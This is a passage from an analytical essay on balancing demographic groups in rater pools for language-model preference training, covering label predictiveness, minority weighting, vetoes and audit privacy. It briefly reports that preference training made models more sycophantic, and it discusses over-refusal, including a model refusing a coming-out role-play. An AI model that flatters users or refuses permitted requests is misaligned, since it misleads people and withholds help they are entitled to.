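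Even a representative pool can reward answers that are bad for the people in it. In *PRISM-X*, training on participants' preferences made models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. A developer therefore needs some independent check on its models' effects.

### Do demographic labels predict judgments?

If age, gender or ethnicity only weakly predicts people's preferences, balancing a pool on these attributes may achieve little. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) states that demographic attributes define constituencies but should not be confused with the people a model is meant to reflect.

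Recent studies find that demographic labels predict individual judgments poorly. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets in which several people judged whether the same text was offensive or unsafe. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's judgments of the same text, and in one of the datasets, DICES, the most any attribute explained was 1.7%. Overall agreement was 63 to 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

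Other studies found no measurable group differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which course of action was better in each of many everyday situations, and their choices were consistent across every demographic group recorded. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that race, gender and age did not explain how much PRISM participants liked human-sounding answers.

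Members of the same group also often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within gender, political and ethnic groups and found scores from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within each of the five countries they studied.

Studies also show clear differences between groups. Ali and colleagues found that Black participants rated the same answers 58% higher for sensitivity than White participants did, and that people aged 51 to 60 rated answers about 41% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30. In the instructions PRISM participants wrote, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly, caring model, and people with graduate degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis of the instructions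 exploratory because they had no prior hypotheses and tested many combinations.

How much ratings differ between demographic groups depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found strong demographic effects in ratings of toxic comments and of doctors' communication with patients, but weak effects in ratings of chatbot safety. The chatbot safety ratings came from DICES, the dataset in which Wang and colleagues also found the weakest effects.

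Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed evidence. They asked language models to predict people's judgments, with and without a demographic profile of each person. When the models reasoned about the profile, their accuracy for individuals barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error in estimating the population's average judgment fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging many people's judgments largely cancels out individual quirks but preserves systematic differences. However, part of the gain arose because the profiles also improved the models' estimates of how people in general would react.

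Weak predictors of preference can still matter for training. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in choices, and two people from the same group agree one percentage point more often than two people from different groups. But with a neutral starting model and β = 0.1, a model trained on the first group gives answer 1 in 88% of cases, and one trained on the second gives it in 12%.

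The objection therefore holds for individuals but not always for pools. Before balancing a pool, a developer could have several people judge the same prompts and check which attributes are linked to different average choices. It is also useful to check whether knowing which person made each judgment predicts choices as well as demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some studies credit demographics with better predictions without making this comparison.

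Collecting this information reduces raters' privacy. Religion, ethnicity and political views are sensitive, and paid raters may feel they have to disclose them. The only related evidence here is about personalisation, not audits. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that adapt a model using their explicit feedback, and 53 to methods that infer their preferences from data such as demographics or chat history.

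An audit needs much less information than personalisation. A developer needs only each group's total weight in training to calculate an index. An outside body could hold the raters' answers and return these totals, leaving out any group so small that its total could identify someone. Proportional voting rules need no group labels, but they cannot reveal that a group is missing from the pool of raters.

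### Small minorities

Proportional influence may be too little for a very small group. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. But a group with 1% of the influence and unusual preferences may lose on everything that matters to it. Coyne also mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even if they are too few to qualify for representation.

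One remedy is to give each group the same weight. Lerner and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different demographic groups' judgments and combined them equally. The combination predicted the judgments of people at the intersections of groups better than a single classifier that weighted every judgment equally. They suggest it may have worked by reducing the imbalance in how many judgments each group supplied. Weights proportional to population share could also reduce that imbalance.

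If each group has equal weight, the result depends on how the analyst divides people. In the three-group example, A, B and C would each have a third of the influence, so C's advantage ratio would be 1.67. If the analyst then split C into two groups, its members would have half the influence, and the ratio would rise to 2.5. Square-root weights also favour small groups, but the usual argument for them assumes that people in the same group choose independently.

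A developer can hear more from a minority without giving it more influence. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the developer could recruit 50 of its members for a pool of 1,000 and give their comparisons about a fifth of the normal weight. The group's influence would then be proportional to its population share, and the developer could learn the group's preferences from 50 people instead of 10.

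Some protections should not depend on a group's size. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some replies unsafe that the majority had called safe. They suggest combining the majority's rules with rules that describe these groups' objections, and counting a reply as unsafe if either set flags it, which in effect gives each group a veto.

Giving more groups a veto blocks more harmless replies. If ten groups each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block 40% of harmless replies. A veto also can't prevent harmful refusals, because it only blocks answers. About 11% of PRISM participants mentioned guardrails in their instructions, and 23% of those opposed them. One described a model's refusal to role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. Both refusals and unsafe answers can harm minorities,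 so a few narrow protections, for example against answers that demean a group, are safer than a general veto.

### Equal influence and unequal satisfaction

Proportional influence does not guarantee a group the answers it wants, because success also depends on luck. Raters may also mean different things by the same criterion. In the PRISM instructions, truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. Some who asked for it wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted unpopular views without censorship. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can likewise mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. If groups read the word differently, proportional weights would still combine ratings of different qualities.

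This is a good reason to measure satisfaction as well as influence, but not instead of it. Equal votes don't guarantee equal satisfaction with a government either, and few people would give up their vote because the current government suited them. Under the authority model, influence matters because it lets people defend their interests if their preferences or circumstances change.

The average loss from sharing one model may be modest. In *PRISM-X*, participants blindly compared the first replies of four models. They chose a model tuned to their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a model given a description of the participant 17.7%. After longer conversations, the individually tuned model scored only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. This supports training on a varied pool, at least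 for ordinary conversations, but the pooled model could serve a small group badly without much effect on the average. The individual tuning also used only a few conversations from each person.

### Influence outside the rater pool

The question a developer asks raters may matter more than who the raters are. Lerner and colleagues asked the same people for their own opinion and for their guess at the average American's opinion. The difference between older and younger raters was statistically significant for both questions, but in opposite directions. A developer could therefore reverse the apparent effect of having too many young raters by changing the question.

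The rating scale matters too. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the same ratings converted to a yes-or-no scale.

Zhang and colleagues' test of 21 models also suggests that something besides each company's choice of raters shapes the results. When answering in English, all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models came from different developers, though the developers' rater pools may have been skewed in similar ways.

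The composition of the pool still matters, since raters decide between answers within the limits that developers set. But Coyne warns that a company might advertise its raters as independent while keeping most of the control itself, and so appear to share responsibility for harm that is still the company's responsibility. A company that reports a low index should therefore also publish the raters' instructions and say how often it overruled or discarded their judgments.
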